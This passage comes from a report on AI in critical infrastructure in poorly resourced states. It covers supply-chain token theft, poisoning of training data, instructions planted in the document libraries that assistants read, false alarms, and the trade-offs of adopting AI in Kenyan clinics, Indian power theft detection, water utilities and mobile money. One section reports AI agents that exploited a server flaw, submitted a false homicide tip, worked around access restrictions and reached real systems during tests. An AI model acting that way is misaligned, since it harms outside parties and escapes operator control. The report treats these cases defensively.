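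In 2025, intruders stole data from organisations that used Drift, an AI chat agent from the sales software company Salesloft. They got into Salesloft's development platform between March and June and stole the tokens that connected Drift to other applications, according to *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, a client alert. Between 8 and 18 August, they used the tokens to copy large volumes of data from Drift customers' accounts at Salesforce, which stores companies' customer records. Google's researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that they knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

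Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, think the thieves mainly wanted credentials, since they searched the copied data for passwords and keys to other cloud services. On 9 August the thieves also read email in a very small number of Google accounts. They could reach only the accounts specifically connected to Drift, not the rest of the customer's mail, which is good evidence for keeping permissions narrow.

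The case mainly shows what can happen when hundreds of organisations give one supplier standing access to their records. It is only weak evidence about AI itself, because the attackers didn't need to trick the chat agent or even talk to it, and any product holding the same tokens would have served them equally well.

On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens, which ended the intruders' access through Drift for every customer, including any that had noticed nothing. Such central action helps an operator without security staff, but customers still had to clean up themselves. Larsen and colleagues advise them to review every application connected to Drift, search the exposed records for secrets and replace each one they find. The intruders had deleted their queries but not the logs, so a customer with someone able to read the logs could still see what had been taken.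 The hypothetical utility has no list of its connected products, and its engineer would probably not know where to start.

A case from 2026 followed much the same route. Anthropic's September report on misuse describes criminals who broke into an online software provider and used that access to extract data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. They then copied more than 2,100 sets of Microsoft login tokens, covering over 40 companies, in about 34 hours. The attackers used their own AI agents for nearly all the work, but they got in through a supplier, not through an AI product that the victims had installed. The same criminal network also stole keys to AI services from the victims' software vendors and used one of the keys in a break-in at a French retail chain.

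The nearest example from 2026 of an attack through the AI itself is the one in which an attacker planted instructions in the vendor's test system, which then disclosed credentials. Anthropic also lists planted instructions among the forms of opportunistic attack, naming LiteLLM and OpenClaw, two programs that organisations use to run models and agents. The list includes no numbers.

Survey data don't show how much loose permissions contribute to AI-related security incidents. Choi cites an IBM finding that 97% of organisations reporting such an incident lacked proper access controls for AI. But Choi also cites a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which only 22% of organisations applied such controls consistently. Most organisations without an incident probably lack them too, so the 97% is weaker evidence than it looks.

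This problem is worse for defensive AI, because some of it needs administrator rights. Thapa and colleagues also describe protective systems that amplify a disturbance instead of damping it. Suppose a tool locks any account that shows suspicious logins. An attacker who knows this can fake suspicious logins on the engineer's account and lock out the only person able to respond. The utility would need a tested way to overrule the tool from a local console, but a utility that bought the tool because it lacked staff is unlikely to have tested one.

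### False readings and planted instructions

An intruder who can change a plant's records can corrupt a model trained on them. Water utilities often look for leaks at night, when customers use little water. If an intruder raised the recorded night flow by 1% a week, it would be about 30% too high after six months. A leak detector retrained on those records would treat the higher flow as normal and could miss a real leak of that size.

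Segmentation limits this by keeping the intruder out of the historian, and a monthly comparison with a separate meter would expose the tampering. An offline backup also gives the utility clean records for retraining. Testing the model when it arrives is a weaker control because, as Thapa and colleagues note, attackers can poison training data so that a model misbehaves only under particular conditions and therefore passes ordinary tests that don't include them. With none of these controls, the utility would discover the fault only when a street floods, and might well blame the detector's maker.

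Attackers can also plant instructions in documents. An assistant that answers questions from a library of manuals searches the library and sends the most relevant passages to a language model along with the question. The model receives the passages and the question as one text and has no fully reliable way to distinguish an engineer's request from a sentence hidden in a manual. That sentence might tell it to leave out a safety warning or send a file to an outside address.

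Ordinary permissions can limit the damage by restricting who may edit the library and what the assistant may do after reading it. An assistant that can only display text to an engineer can mislead them but can't send the file. At the hypothetical utility, the pump contractor's stolen password gives access to everything on the OT side, so the thief could change any manual stored there without needing to log in again afterward.

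Thapa and colleagues want operators to verify where documents, data and models came from, for example through digital signatures. They acknowledge that this establishes origin but not safe behaviour. A vendor's signed advisory may be genuine but still give bad advice for a particular plant.

### Shared suppliers and unapproved tools

Suppose 20 towns each run their own pump software, and each system has a 2% chance of failing seriously in a given year. An average of 0.4 systems fail per year, and two rarely fail together. If all 20 towns rent one AI service with the same 2% chance of failing, the average is still 0.4, but all 20 systems fail at once, on average one year in 50. A national team that can restore two towns a week would need ten weeks to restore them all.

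Sharing a supplier may still be worthwhile despite this common-mode failure. A large supplier may be much better at security than a town, and if its chance of failure were 0.5%, the average number of towns affected would fall to 0.1 per year. But if the supplier did fail, the last town would still wait ten weeks. Manual fallback makes that wait tolerable, and towns without it would be worst off when a shared failure overwhelms the national team.

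Buying from several suppliers spreads the risk only if the suppliers are independent of one another. Tools for listing an AI product's components are still immature, according to Thapa and colleagues. A ministry could therefore buy from two vendors for safety and never learn that both rent the same model.

Staff can also leak plant documents through AI tools that nobody approved, known as shadow AI. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that data used to train a model may remain accessible longer than the original readings would have. They recommend logging connections to AI services and inspecting what staff send. A utility that keeps no logs can do neither, so it would learn of a leak only if an attacker used the document.

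A "foundations first" approach offers little protection here. An engineer with a broken pump at midnight and no approved AI tool has a good reason to try a public one, so officially refusing AI may increase unofficial use. Offering one approved tool, removing passwords from diagrams and giving staff a short list of documents that must never leave the utility would cost less than monitoring.

### One false document in a power grid

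Thapa and colleagues sort the risks of advanced AI in infrastructure into five dimensions. Capability emergence covers the new abilities AI gives attackers and defenders. Infiltration pathways are the ways a compromise enters through data, models or suppliers, and cross-system propagation is the spread of a failure from one system to others. Control authority concerns who or what really decides, and response capacity is the organisation's ability to detect, contain and recover from incidents.

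The paper illustrates the dimensions with a hypothetical company that runs a high-voltage grid. The company uses a vendor's AI assistant to sort incidents, plan maintenance and support decisions. The assistant draws on manuals, incident tickets, vendors' advisories and notes on the grid's layout. During a stressful period, an attacker corrupts one of these sources, and the assistant recommends an unsafe but plausible action.

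This example, with invented numbers, shows how a false advisory in a document read by an AI assistant could cause a blackout. Three lines each carry 200 megawatts into a city, and each can safely carry 350. A storm disables one line, so the other two carry 300 each. An alarm then sounds for a connector on one of them. The control-room operator asks the assistant what to do, and it relies on the false advisory and recommends switching that line off for inspection. If the operator agrees, all 600 megawatts move to the remaining line, which can safely carry only 350. Automatic protection disconnects it, and the city loses power.

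| Dimension | Step in the scenario | Control that would stop it there |
|---|---|---|
| Capability emergence | The attacker uses AI to write a convincing advisory in the vendor's style | None that the grid company controls |
| Infiltration pathways | The false advisory enters the assistant's library | Few people can edit the library, and somebody confirms new advisories with the vendor by another channel |
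| Control authority | The operator, tired and short of time, accepts the recommendation | A fixed check, separate from the AI, refuses any switching that would overload another line |
| Cross-system propagation | The extra load strains neighbouring lines, and other tools reuse the false advice | Protection limits that AI can't change, and no automatic reuse of the assistant's notes |
| Response capacity | Nobody knows whether the vendor or the company should act, and the assistant stays on | A rehearsed plan that names who switches it off, saves its records and restores power without it |

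The dimensions are not meant as a sequence, and in this example the human decision comes before the spread. The fixed check is probably the best of these controls. It doesn't need to detect the attacker or the false document, because 600 megawatts is more than 350 whoever wrote the advisory. But it does need data showing that the storm has already disabled a line. A grid company with poor monitoring might run the check as if all three lines were working, find that the two left after switching could safely carry 600 megawatts, and approve the switching.

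A false passage in a paper manual could also mislead an operator, but the assistant makes the attack easier by finding the passage when it does the most harm and repeating it to every shift, perhaps without showing where it came from. Operators could recover some of the lost protection by requiring the assistant to show its source, though they would still have to read it during a storm.

No public case yet shows an attacker using AI that an operator had installed to cause physical damage in a state with weak security capacity. The thefts through Drift took data and credentials. Research is also thin: of the 226 sources that Thapa and colleagues reviewed, 157 cover new capabilities and only 23 cover spread between systems, which they concede is hard to observe. The lack of cases is mildly reassuring, but it may partly reflect how few of these operators have connected AI to their plants, and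 an operator without logs could mistake an attack for a broken pump.

### Drift, false alarms and lost skills

A model trained on a plant's past data becomes less accurate as the plant changes, which engineers call drift. If the utility replaces a pump, a detector trained on the old pump's vibrations may report the new one as faulty. Retraining on recent data solves this problem but can hide faults that develop slowly. As a bearing wears out over a year, each round of training data includes a little more vibration, and the model may come to treat the worn bearing as normal.

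The cheapest control is for the utility to compare the AI's demand forecast each day with a simple estimate, such as demand on the same day last week. If the AI does worse than that estimate over a month, staff return to the old rule. A spreadsheet is enough, provided the meters work and somebody checks it. If nobody does, the forecasts can get worse for months before a tank runs low.

False alarms take up staff time, a small operator's scarcest resource. Suppose a fault detector checks a pump every five minutes, or 105,120 times a year, and wrongly raises an alarm on 1% of the checks. That makes about 1,050 false alarms a year. If the pump has six real faults a year and the detector catches them all, about one alarm in 176 is real. At 20 minutes each, the false alarms would take 350 hours, and the hypothetical engineer has only 208 to spare. The engineer would soon ignore the detector, including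 its alarms for the six real faults.

A small design change, sounding the alarm only after three bad checks in a row, would cut the chance of a false alarm from one in a hundred to one in a million if the errors were independent. The gain would be smaller in practice because real errors tend to come in runs, as when a loose sensor keeps giving bad readings. A utility should ask the vendor how many false alarms to expect per week at its own plant, since a system that is 99% accurate can still produce a thousand.

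When AI is reliable, staff get out of the habit of checking it. If an operator approves a pumping schedule each morning and one in 200 is dangerous, the operator will see fewer than two dangerous schedules a year, after months of approving good ones. Thapa and colleagues call this excessive trust automation bias and think the persuasive output of today's models makes it worse. A supervisor could test for it by occasionally slipping a bad schedule into a practice copy of the system that can't reach the pumps.

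Losing manual skills is more dangerous at a small utility. Large plants spread these skills over several shifts, but a small one may depend on a single person and lose its manual fallback when that person retires. Regular practice therefore has to include whoever will be on call afterward. CISA and its partners also warn that workers may be unable to interpret the AI's output or repair the AI when it fails.

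### When the connection or the supplier fails

When its connection fails, a utility loses any AI that runs in a distant data centre. Losing a forecast wastes some electricity, but losing control of the pumps is much more serious. If the pump controllers keep following the last command they received, and that command was to stop, the utility's tank would fall from full to its fire reserve in eight hours. A safer controller that receives no new command for half an hour returns to its fixed rule of starting the pumps when the tank falls below a set level. The buyer has to ask for this feature and test it by unplugging the connection while staff stand by.

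A supplier can also withdraw a service for reasons that have nothing to do with the customer. In June 2026, days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, US authorities ordered it to stop foreign nationals from using the model. The order also affected Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled both models for all customers, according to B2B News' *Anthropic suspends AI models after US security warning* (2026). Few critical operators probably depended on a model that new, and by October Anthropic was again describing Fable 5 as a general-release model. But a hospital or utility abroad could lose its AI just as abruptly because of another government's decision, and its security staff, however good, could only keep the manual fallback ready.

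### Agents that go beyond their instructions

An AI agent with legitimate access can also do harm without an attacker. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes four kinds of action that its model Claude took on other organisations' systems when it should not have. Some of these systems were websites belonging to US federal, state and local agencies. The table pairs each kind of action with an invented equivalent at a utility.

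| What Claude did | Possible equivalent at a utility | Control that would limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server | An agent that can't open a report breaks into the server that holds it | Patching, and segmentation between the agent and other servers |
| Submitted a sensitive form on a real website | An agent asked to draft a notice about unsafe water publishes it | Human approval before anything leaves the utility |
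| Worked around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee | An agent without access to customer records finds a stored password and uses it | No passwords in files that the agent can read |
| Used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web tool | An agent reaches an outside site that the utility thought it had blocked | A firewall that allows only listed destinations |

Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026) reports that Anthropic considers most of this behaviour a kind of "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't finish a task. Such behaviour is more dangerous where baseline security is poor, because an agent looking for another way to finish its task is likely to find one on a network with shared passwords and unpatched servers. Written instructions are a weak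 limit on such an agent, so the operator should enforce limits in accounts, firewalls and controllers that the agent can't change.

In the best-documented case, a small one from 18 July 2026, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders. The model wrote "I may have information regarding this case" in the site's form, said it had seen somebody nearby who matched the description, and submitted it, according to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). It left the name and contact fields blank.

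CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that the police learned of the false tip on 7 October, when Anthropic told them. That was 81 days after it was submitted. They then found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached investigators. An ordinary filter had contained the harm. A small agency that sent every tip straight to a detective could have lost days to this one, and a state without a law or a contact point for incidents might never have received the warning.

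Anthropic judged that the cases it had identified had minimal real-world impact. Outsiders can't check most of that judgement because Anthropic didn't name the organisations, partly at their request. One of its remedies was to cut live web access for its internal evaluations, which is a form of segmentation (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*).

In more serious incidents earlier in the year, Claude models gained unauthorised access to outsiders' real systems during four cyber evaluations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the evaluators had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a wrong setting had left them connected. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the mistake to a misunderstanding between Anthropic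 and a testing partner. A utility can make the same mistake if it takes a vendor's word that an AI system is isolated. It should test this by trying to reach the internet from the machine that runs the AI.

In a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and set the model a hacking task, and the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards, so the rate doesn't carry over to a billing assistant. The result is more relevant to defensive AI, which operators may also want to run with safeguards relaxed so that it can probe their own systems.

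Finding such behaviour afterwards can be slow even for a company that keeps detailed records. One of the four evaluation incidents dates from January, but Anthropic found it only in August because its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed a set of them. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged in the first stage, and found no other case as severe.

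The hypothetical utility could not do anything similar. Suppose its agent takes 50 actions a day and the engineer reads the logs for an hour a week. The engineer would have about ten seconds for each action and no time to investigate any of them. Software could select the suspicious ones, as Claude did for Anthropic, but somebody would still have to judge the selection. An operator this short of staff is safer withholding a permission than granting it and relying on the logs.

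Refusing AI doesn't remove this risk, because other people's agents can still reach a public website. Philadelphia's police had not deployed the model that sent them the tip. A ministry with an online form for benefit claims or medical appointments could receive thousands of submissions from agents, some mistaken and some malicious. The ministry needs a filter and a person who checks anything unusual before it pays a claim or books an appointment.

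## What deployments in health, power, water and payments gain and risk

A ministry that keeps AI out of its critical systems avoids the failures AI would add, but patients and customers lose any benefits it would have brought. The size of that loss and the quality of the evidence differ by sector. Researchers have tested a clinical tool in a randomised trial in Kenya. Indian electricity companies announce how much theft they find with AI, but these counts don't show how much they would have found without it. The water and mobile-money examples use invented figures, so they show how the choice works but not how large the benefit is in any real country.

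### A second opinion in Nairobi's clinics

Penda Health, a social enterprise, runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients see clinical officers rather than doctors. The officers have three years of training and a supervised internship. As an officer fills in the electronic record, a tool called AI Consult sends the notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o language model and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The officer must acknowledge a red alert before continuing, but decides how to respond. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a yellow alert that led an officer to check the heart of a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. A specialist then confirmed a heart defect.

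AI Consult can't order a test or prescribe a drug, and Penda removes names, contact details and identity numbers before the model processes the notes. The full records are in a cloud system that Penda adopted in 2017 (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*). An attacker who took over AI Consult could give clinicians bad advice, but one who took over the record system could steal or encrypt every patient's history.

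*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 52 clinical officers were given a record system with the AI tool and 51 were given the same system without it. The analysis covered 9,347 patients seen between April and July 2025 and counted treatment failures within 14 days, such as symptoms that had not cleared up, an unplanned hospital visit or a missed diagnosis.

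Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the group without it. But the groups had different mixes of clinics. At one clinic, for example, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without it. After adjusting for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, though the data are compatible with anything from 45% lower to 8% higher. That is about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. The trial was large enough to detect a halving of the failure rate but not a modest improvement. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take a trial of about 139,000 people, about 15 times as many as this one had.

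The tool clearly improved the notes. Six Kenyan family physicians reviewed notes from 2,000 visits without knowing which officers had used it, and the odds that they found the diagnosis appropriate were 74% higher in the AI group. In an earlier study of 39,849 visits, which OpenAI funded and helped write, reviewers also worked from the notes and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with the tool.

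Better clinical notes don't necessarily mean better care. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), health workers at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, wrote a care plan for each patient, read a model's comments and revised the plan. An on-site doctor also examined each patient and rated both plans without knowing which was which. The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients, and academic physicians who read the notes preferred the revised plans, but the doctors who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. The health workers followed about a third of the model's recommendations, and were only slightly better than chance at choosing those that brought them closer to the doctor's decisions.

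Neither a reviewer nor a model can tell from the notes alone what the health worker failed to notice. This is only part of the explanation, because giving the model the doctor's own account of the symptoms closed only a small part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the doctors'. Newer models would probably give better advice than GPT-4o did, and Agweyu and colleagues treat their result as a benchmark for one version of the tool.

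### How safe the clinical tool is

In early 2024, Penda audited 100 cases from the first version of AI Consult and found no unsafe advice. Trained physicians later reviewed 1,469 records from July to September 2024 and found harmful recommendations in 7.8% of visits (Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues, 2026, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*). If Penda's audit had applied the same standard to similar cases, the chance of finding none would have been well under one in a thousand. A ministry should therefore be wary of approving a clinical tool based on its operator's own audit.

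Of the 115 harmful recommendations, 67 reached the clinicians' final notes. But in 118 visits, the tool helped clinicians remove all the risk in their original notes. In the later trial, physicians judged 4.2% of the red alerts they reviewed to be unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The two studies' rates measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show how much the tool improved.

The trial found no serious harm to patients from the tool, but its safety monitoring covered patients' health, not intrusions. The closest thing to a security incident was a wrong setting in the record system that let some officers in the control group use AI Consult. Penda's trial partners corrected it promptly, but a similar mistake could expose patients' records to the wrong people. Outside oversight was also limited because Kenya's medical device regulator decided that the tool was not its responsibility.

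In the trial's control group, 51 officers treated thousands of patients without AI Consult for almost three months, and their patients did about as well as those whose officers used it. If the tool fails, clinicians can work as the control group did. The trial was too short to show whether officers who had relied on the tool for years would still manage without it, and Agweyu and colleagues warn that long reliance could erode their skills. Losing the record system would be much worse, as it was at the Costa Rican hospital whose staff went back to paper.

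For a network of clinics like Penda's that sees 10,000 patients a month, the trial's estimate implies about 50 more treatment failures for each month of delay, though the true figure could range from 130 more to ten fewer. The model would cost four cents a patient, or $400 a month. Antibiotic spending also fell by about 15 cents a patient in the trial, which would save $1,500 a month, but the researchers added that analysis afterwards. Neither dollar figure includes the record system or the coaching that Penda needed before clinicians acted on the alerts.

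A cautious ministry could start with fixed reminders, which are cheaper than AI. Before it used AI, Penda added reminders for common conditions to its record system while also running other quality programmes. Adherence to national guidelines rose from about 40% to over 90% within a year. The reminders covered far fewer situations than AI Consult does, but they needed no outside model.

The Kenyan evidence best supports limited adoption. The benefit is uncertain and probably modest, but the tool only advises, the model doesn't receive patients' names, and clinics can work without it. A public clinic that still keeps paper records, however, would first have to put them into a computer system, which would add far more risk than the AI. It should have a tested backup and a routine for working on paper before it adopts either.

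### Finding stolen electricity in India

Theft and technical losses cost Indian electricity distributors more than ₹90,000 crore (roughly $10 billion) a year, according to India Smart Grid Forum's *AI Powered ATC Loss Monitoring* (2026). The figure comes from an industry body and may be somewhat too high, but a distributor that can't find the theft still has less to spend on repairs and security.

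An electricity distributor in Madhya Pradesh, India, uses AI to search the smart-meter readings of nearly 1.8 million customers for unusual patterns, then sends inspectors to check them. The Hitavada's *National-level award to MPPKVVCL for effective use of AI/ML* (2026) reports that 8,887 inspections found 4,059 irregularities (46%), and that the company assessed the amount owed at ₹8.33 crore, or about $1 million.

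These are the company's own figures, and there is no comparison group. A rough comparison is possible with a sister company in the west of the state, which inspected more than 98,000 sites between January and November 2026 and found over 41,000 cases of theft or irregularity, or about 42%, according to Free Press Journal's *MP West Discom Detects Over 41,000 Power Theft And Irregularity Cases* (2026). It billed ₹93 crore, or about ₹9,500 per inspection, compared with ₹9,400 at the company that won an award for its AI. If the western inspectors chose their sites by hand, AI added little, but if they also used meter data, the comparison can't show what AI adds. The award-winning company could find out by letting experienced staff choose every fourth site and comparing the results.

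The western company also collected only about three quarters of what it billed, so the sums that companies assess overstate the gain. In neighbouring Maharashtra, the distributor credits AI and 190 inspection squads together with detecting 27,964 theft cases in three months (The Hitavada, *MSEDCL detects over 28,000 power theft cases in 3 months*, 2026). That total doesn't show how many cases the squads would have found without AI.

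The best before-and-after evidence comes from Jamaica, where about a quarter of the electricity was stolen or lost. ESMAP, a World Bank energy programme that supported the project, reports that the share of successful investigations doubled in the first months after the utility started using a machine-learning model on large and commercial accounts. The project is old, and this is its funder's own account. The gain may not have lasted, since a first search may catch the easiest cases, and ESMAP notes that theft had previously fallen after each manual campaign and then risen again.

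In Karachi, Pakistan, the electricity distributor replaced bare wires with insulated, bundled cables that are hard to tap. *Down to the Wire* (2026), a study published by Duke University's Nicholas Institute, found that the cables reduced losses, increased the number of paying customers and were followed by fewer deliberate power cuts. The cables contain no software, so they added no new target for cyberattacks. Researchers are preparing a registered trial, *Technology and Audit Interventions to Combat Theft in Pakistan's Power Sector* (2026), to compare technology and audits as ways to reduce theft. Its results could show whether it is better to spend money on data or hardware.

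### What access an electricity company gives its AI

A theft detector only needs to read data, and an inspector checks each suspected case before the company bills anyone. allAfrica's *Netzence Develops Energy Theft Monitoring Device, Issue Carbon Credit* describes a similar Nigerian product, whose sensors send readings to a central cloud service. Trained staff then decide whether an alert is worth a visit. If the software fails, inspectors can go back to choosing sites themselves.

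The main risks are to the data and the meters. Readings from 1.8 million households can show when each home is empty, so a company should know which cloud service holds them and who can log in. Many smart meters can also cut off a customer remotely. The detector doesn't need that function, so its account shouldn't have it. The published results cover inspections and revenue but neither of these risks.

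Grid companies also use AI to forecast solar and wind output, because they have to buy other power when a forecast is wrong. Such errors can cost one Indian state ₹10 million (about $120,000) in a day, according to Open Climate Fix's *Accurate forecasting tools are essential to support India's renewables boom* (2025). Open Climate Fix supplies forecasts to the grid operator in the state of Rajasthan and claims they have reduced its costs, but gives no figure for the saving.

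Rajasthan has invited bids for an AI system to replace its spreadsheets, according to Saur Energy's *Rajasthan Issues Tender for AI-Based Energy Portfolio Management System*. The system would go beyond forecasting to schedule and dispatch power and support bidding in electricity markets, according to Construction World's *Rajasthan Issues Tender For AI-Based Energy Portfolio Management*. If staff approve each schedule, a bad one would mostly cost money. If schedules went straight to power stations, an intruder or a faulty model could leave the grid short of supply within minutes, and the state would need much stronger controls than a theft detector requires.

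India's rules for AI in critical infrastructure are still developing. A report commissioned by the security company Palo Alto Networks found that no single Indian authority could certify the safety of AI in critical systems (Entrepreneur India, *Indo-Pacific Faces Growing AI Risks in Critical Infrastructure*, 2025). In October 2026 the power ministry launched a five-year framework that combines smart meters, AI and stronger cybersecurity for distributors (Business Standard, *Power ministry launches framework for digitalisation of distribution sector*, 2026).

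Some distributors may have to wait for AI's benefits. Subramaniam (2026), in *From Meters to Machine Learning*, surveyed utilities in the states of Tamil Nadu and Odisha and concluded that digital infrastructure, data that different systems can share, and in-house skills will determine whether AI works at scale. A distributor without reliable meter data would gain little from buying a detector early, even with strong security.

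Theft detection is a good case for limited adoption, and there is little reason to delay it where the meters already work. AI that dispatches power is a better case for building the foundations first.

### Leaks and a month of delay at the water utility

How much AI benefits the hypothetical water utility depends on what its staff would have done without it. Eight of the leak forecaster's 18 warnings point to real leaks. If each leak wastes 100 cubic metres of water a day, and treating and pumping a cubic metre costs 25 cents, the eight leaks cost $200 a day. A vendor could honestly claim that fixing them saves $6,000 a month.

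But if the crew can check ten pipe sections a week, it would check all 210 in 21 weeks without AI, finding the average leak after about ten and a half weeks. With the forecaster's list, it would find the eight leaks after about one week on average. The forecaster therefore saves nine or ten weeks of leakage, worth about $13,000, each time the crew checks the whole network. That is still a good return on software that only reads exported data, but it is much less than $6,000 every month.

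The vendor's pump system makes a harder choice, because it comes in a version that sends commands. For any system, the utility can compare the benefit it loses in a month of delay with the breach loss it avoids in that month:

loss avoided per month = added yearly chance of a breach × cost of the breach ÷ 12

Suppose, using invented figures, that the pump system saves $10,000 a month in electricity if it controls the pumps and $7,000 if it is read-only and just recommends a schedule. The version with control adds five percentage points to the yearly chance of a serious breach, and the read-only version adds half a point. A breach costs $3 million if the staff can't run the plant by hand, because the town goes without water for days, and $600,000 if they have practised doing so.

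| Pump system | Benefit lost per month of delay | Breach loss avoided per month | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the pumps, no tested fallback | $10,000 | $12,500 | Wait |
| Runs the pumps, tested fallback | $10,000 | $2,500 | Adopt |
| Read-only, no tested fallback | $7,000 | $1,250 | Adopt |
| Read-only, tested fallback | $7,000 | $250 | Adopt |

The comparison in the first row is close. Waiting is better only if deployment adds more than four percentage points to the chance of a breach, and nobody can estimate that increase reliably. It could easily be two points or eight. The conclusions in the other rows are less sensitive to this estimate. With a tested fallback, waiting is better only if AI control adds more than 20 points. For the read-only version without a fallback, the break-even point is 2.8 points, more than five times the assumed increase.

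The comparison leaves out mistakes the system makes without an attacker, which count against giving it control. It also leaves out harm to people, and properly pricing a few days of unsafe water would probably put the cost of a breach well above $3 million. The estimated benefit could be too high, since it comes from the vendor. If control actually saved $5,000, a utility without a fallback would clearly do better to wait, but one with a fallback would still do better to adopt the system.

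Delay protects the town only if the utility uses the time to prepare and test manual operation. If that takes four months, the utility gives up $40,000 in savings and avoids $50,000 in expected breach losses. Using the read-only version in the meantime also gains it $5,750 a month, after allowing for the small extra risk. On these figures, the best plan is to use the read-only version now and decide whether to give the AI control once manual operation has been shown to work.

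Limited adoption therefore suits the leak forecaster and the read-only schedules. Direct control of the pumps should wait until the foundations are in place. The most valuable of these is the practised fallback, because it reduces the harm from every kind of failure. Monterrey's water utility kept its attacker out of the plant, but a small town can't count on being as lucky.

### Screening mobile-money payments

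Many people in Africa use mobile money, or payments made by phone, instead of a bank. Gorsky reports that these payments total about $1.4 trillion a year and that deepfakes (fake faces, voices or documents made with AI) account for nearly a tenth of fraud attempts in Kenya. No team could review every payment by hand, so some automatic screening is unavoidable.

Suppose an operator handles 10 million payments a day, of which 2,000 are fraudulent and worth $20 each on average. Its AI can read every payment and hold suspicious ones until the customer confirms them. The operator can choose between two settings.

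| Setting | Frauds stopped per day | Honest payments held per day | Fraud prevented per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 1,600 | 50,000 | $32,000 |
| Strict | 1,000 | 1,000 | $20,000 |

If each wrongly held payment costs the operator a dollar in customer service, the sensitive setting loses $18,000 a day overall and the strict one gains $19,000. The operator therefore needs to know how many legitimate payments a product holds, as well as the share of fraud its supplier advertises that it catches. Held payments also harm customers in ways the operator doesn't pay for, such as when someone can't buy medicine.

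Gorsky warns that imported tools fit African markets poorly, so the gain could be smaller. If a foreign product caught half as many frauds at the strict setting and held twice as many honest payments, the daily gain would fall to $8,000, which is still worth having. The operator can check how well the tool works before letting it hold payments. Penda ran AI Consult in a "shadow mode" for clinicians without access, recording the software's alerts without showing them. An operator could do the same for a month and then compare the payments the AI would have held with later fraud complaints.

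Read-only screening is less useful for payments than for a power company, because a thief may withdraw the cash within minutes. The AI needs authority to hold payments, but not to move money, close accounts or change customers' details. An attacker who took over the AI could then let fraudulent payments through or block honest ones, but could not use it to send money anywhere.

At the strict setting, each month of delay costs the operator about $570,000. If the tool added one percentage point to the yearly chance of a $20 million breach, delay would avoid less than $17,000 a month in expected losses. These invented numbers favour using AI to make up for the operator's staff shortage. The software can do most of the work alone, and a customer can usually reverse a mistaken hold in a few minutes.

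As a fallback if the screening service fails, the operator can either stop all payments until it returns or let them all through. Letting them through would add $20,000 in fraud losses on an ordinary day. If criminals noticed and attempted ten times as many frauds, the total loss would be about $400,000 a day, but stopping 10 million payments would do far more harm. A low limit on transfers to new recipients, which needs no AI, could reduce losses during the outage.

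### Reversible errors, deadly outages and shared suppliers

| Use of AI | Can people reverse its errors? | If the AI stops | Position the case favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to clinicians | Often, if the patient comes back in time | Clinicians work without it | Limited adoption |
| Electricity theft detection | Yes, an inspector checks first | Inspectors choose the sites | Limited adoption |
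| Direct power dispatch | Only within minutes | Operators schedule by hand, if they still can | Foundations first |
| Leak detection | Yes, the crew listens before digging | The crew checks every section | Limited adoption |
| Direct pump control | Within hours, if staff have practised | The town may lose its water | Foundations first |
| Mobile-money screening | Mostly, for held payments | Fixed limits replace it | AI as compensation, with narrow authority |

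These cases favour early adoption where a person can check the AI's output before anything irreversible happens. Even a small benefit can be enough. For example, a clinical tool that costs four cents a patient needs to prevent very few treatment failures to be worthwhile, provided it doesn't cause others.

Outages are most likely to kill people when they hit hospitals or the power and water systems that hospitals depend on. There, the AI is often less important than the system it is connected to. When ransomware hit South Africa's public laboratories, for example, doctors couldn't see test results, and an AI adviser would not have helped them. A health ministry planning to add AI to patient records should spend first on keeping the records available, because losing them, even briefly, does more harm than losing the AI's advice.

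When a whole country relies on one supplier, a single fault can disrupt service everywhere at once. Penda's record system serves only 16 clinics, but a ministry might give one system to every public clinic, and one operator may handle most mobile-money payments. That operator can reduce the risk by trying each new version of its screening tool on a small group of customers first. If it handled 10 million payments a day, a faulty update that wrongly held 5% of them would stop 500,000 a day nationwide, but only about 5,000 if the update had first gone to 1% of customers.

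## Does defensive AI work without skilled staff, repair capacity or assured access?

AI can make up for missing defensive capacity only if it helps where skilled staff are scarce, somebody can fix the flaws it finds, and the operator can get the tool and keep access to it. Software can finish a few defensive jobs by itself, such as holding a suspicious payment, but most need a person to check an alert, install a fix or phone a town that is under attack. All of them depend on a supplier that keeps offering the tool.

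### What trials with security analysts found

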